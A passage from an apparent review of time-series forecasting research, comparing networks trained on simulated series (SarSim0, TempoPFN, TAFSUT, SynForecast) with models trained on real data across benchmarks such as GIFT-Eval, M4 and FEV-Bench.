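| PatchTST trained on an older simulator, ForecastPFN | 1.346 | 0.949 |
| Chronos-Base, trained largely on real series | 0.870 | 0.878 |
| AutoARIMA, fitted to each series | 1.074 | 0.843 |

A network trained only on SarSim0's simulated series beat Chronos-Base on GIFT-Eval and matched it on the M-Series. It also beat AutoARIMA on GIFT-Eval, although SarSim0 builds its series from the processes that AutoARIMA assumes, but it did worse than AutoARIMA on the M-Series. The choice of simulator mattered a great deal, since the same network trained on ForecastPFN's series did worse than Seasonal Naive on GIFT-Eval. Oreshkin and colleagues also looked for the M4 windows that differed most from their simulated ones. Most had abrupt level shifts or isolated spikes, which testers also add to simulated series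 on purpose.

Others have since reported similar results. In *TempoPFN*, Moroshan, Siems and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network only on simulated series. On three public benchmarks, it outperformed most models trained on real data. In *TAFSUT*, Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on series from a simulator with 24 components. With equal histories, its error was 2.65% lower on GIFT-Eval and 1.53% lower on FEV-Bench, another public collection, than that of Chronos-2 Synth, the version of Chronos-2 that Amazon trained only on simulated series. After further training on a mixture of real and simulated series, TAFSUT ranked fourth of 28 open models on GIFT-Eval and eighth of 24 on FEV-Bench by MASE.

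These scores are free of leaked series, but the simulator can still fit the benchmarks too closely, because Si Salem and colleagues compared eleven versions of it partly by their errors on samples of windows from the same two benchmarks. The further training on real series needed more care because public collections overlap, so they made a separate version of the model for each benchmark and left out the data sets in that benchmark.

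Simulated training data helped small N-HiTS networks only when real data were scarce. Sprangers and colleagues compared networks trained only on SynForecast series with the same networks trained on the M4 series. On daily, monthly and quarterly data with the shortest histories, simulated training gave errors 26% to 34% lower. With full histories, it gave errors 7% to 17% higher at every frequency except hourly, where the missing daily cycle made the gap far larger. The two kinds of training had equal errors at somewhere between 84 and 317 values per series. AutoETS or Seasonal Naive had the lowest error in nine of ten comparisons on M4 data.

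Adding simulated series to real training data often makes forecasts less accurate. Cazaux, Ásgeirsson and Stefánsson (2026), in *Does Synthetic Data Help?*, ran 4,218 experiments with five models on seven public data sets. When they added simulated series to the full real data, accuracy fell in 67% of the trials. With equal amounts of real and simulated data, error rose by 19% for DLinear, 8% for PatchTST and 6% for SegRNN, but fell by 2.3% for TimesNet and 1.6% for iTransformer. Simulated series with a season and a trend did the least harm, and those with regime changes did the most. The test data consist mainly of electricity, traffic and weather records, in which regime changes are rare.

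Cazaux and colleagues highlight that TimesNet did better with 10% of the weather data plus simulated series than with all the real data. But the errors were 0.2841 and 0.2850, a difference of 0.3%, which is less than the typical 0.4% difference between repeated runs of the same model.

They attribute the pattern to architecture, because the two models that gained combine variables, while DLinear and PatchTST do not. That doesn't fit well with the GIFT-Eval results, where PatchTST did best of the networks trained on SarSim0 alone. The difference may lie in the task. Oreshkin and colleagues trained one network for 500,000 steps to forecast many kinds of series. Cazaux and colleagues trained each model for ten epochs to forecast one data set, and every simulated series with a different cycle pulled the model's weights away from the cycle that mattered. DLinear is harmed most, as it was on TimeSynth's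 varied waves, because it has one set of weights for all cycles.
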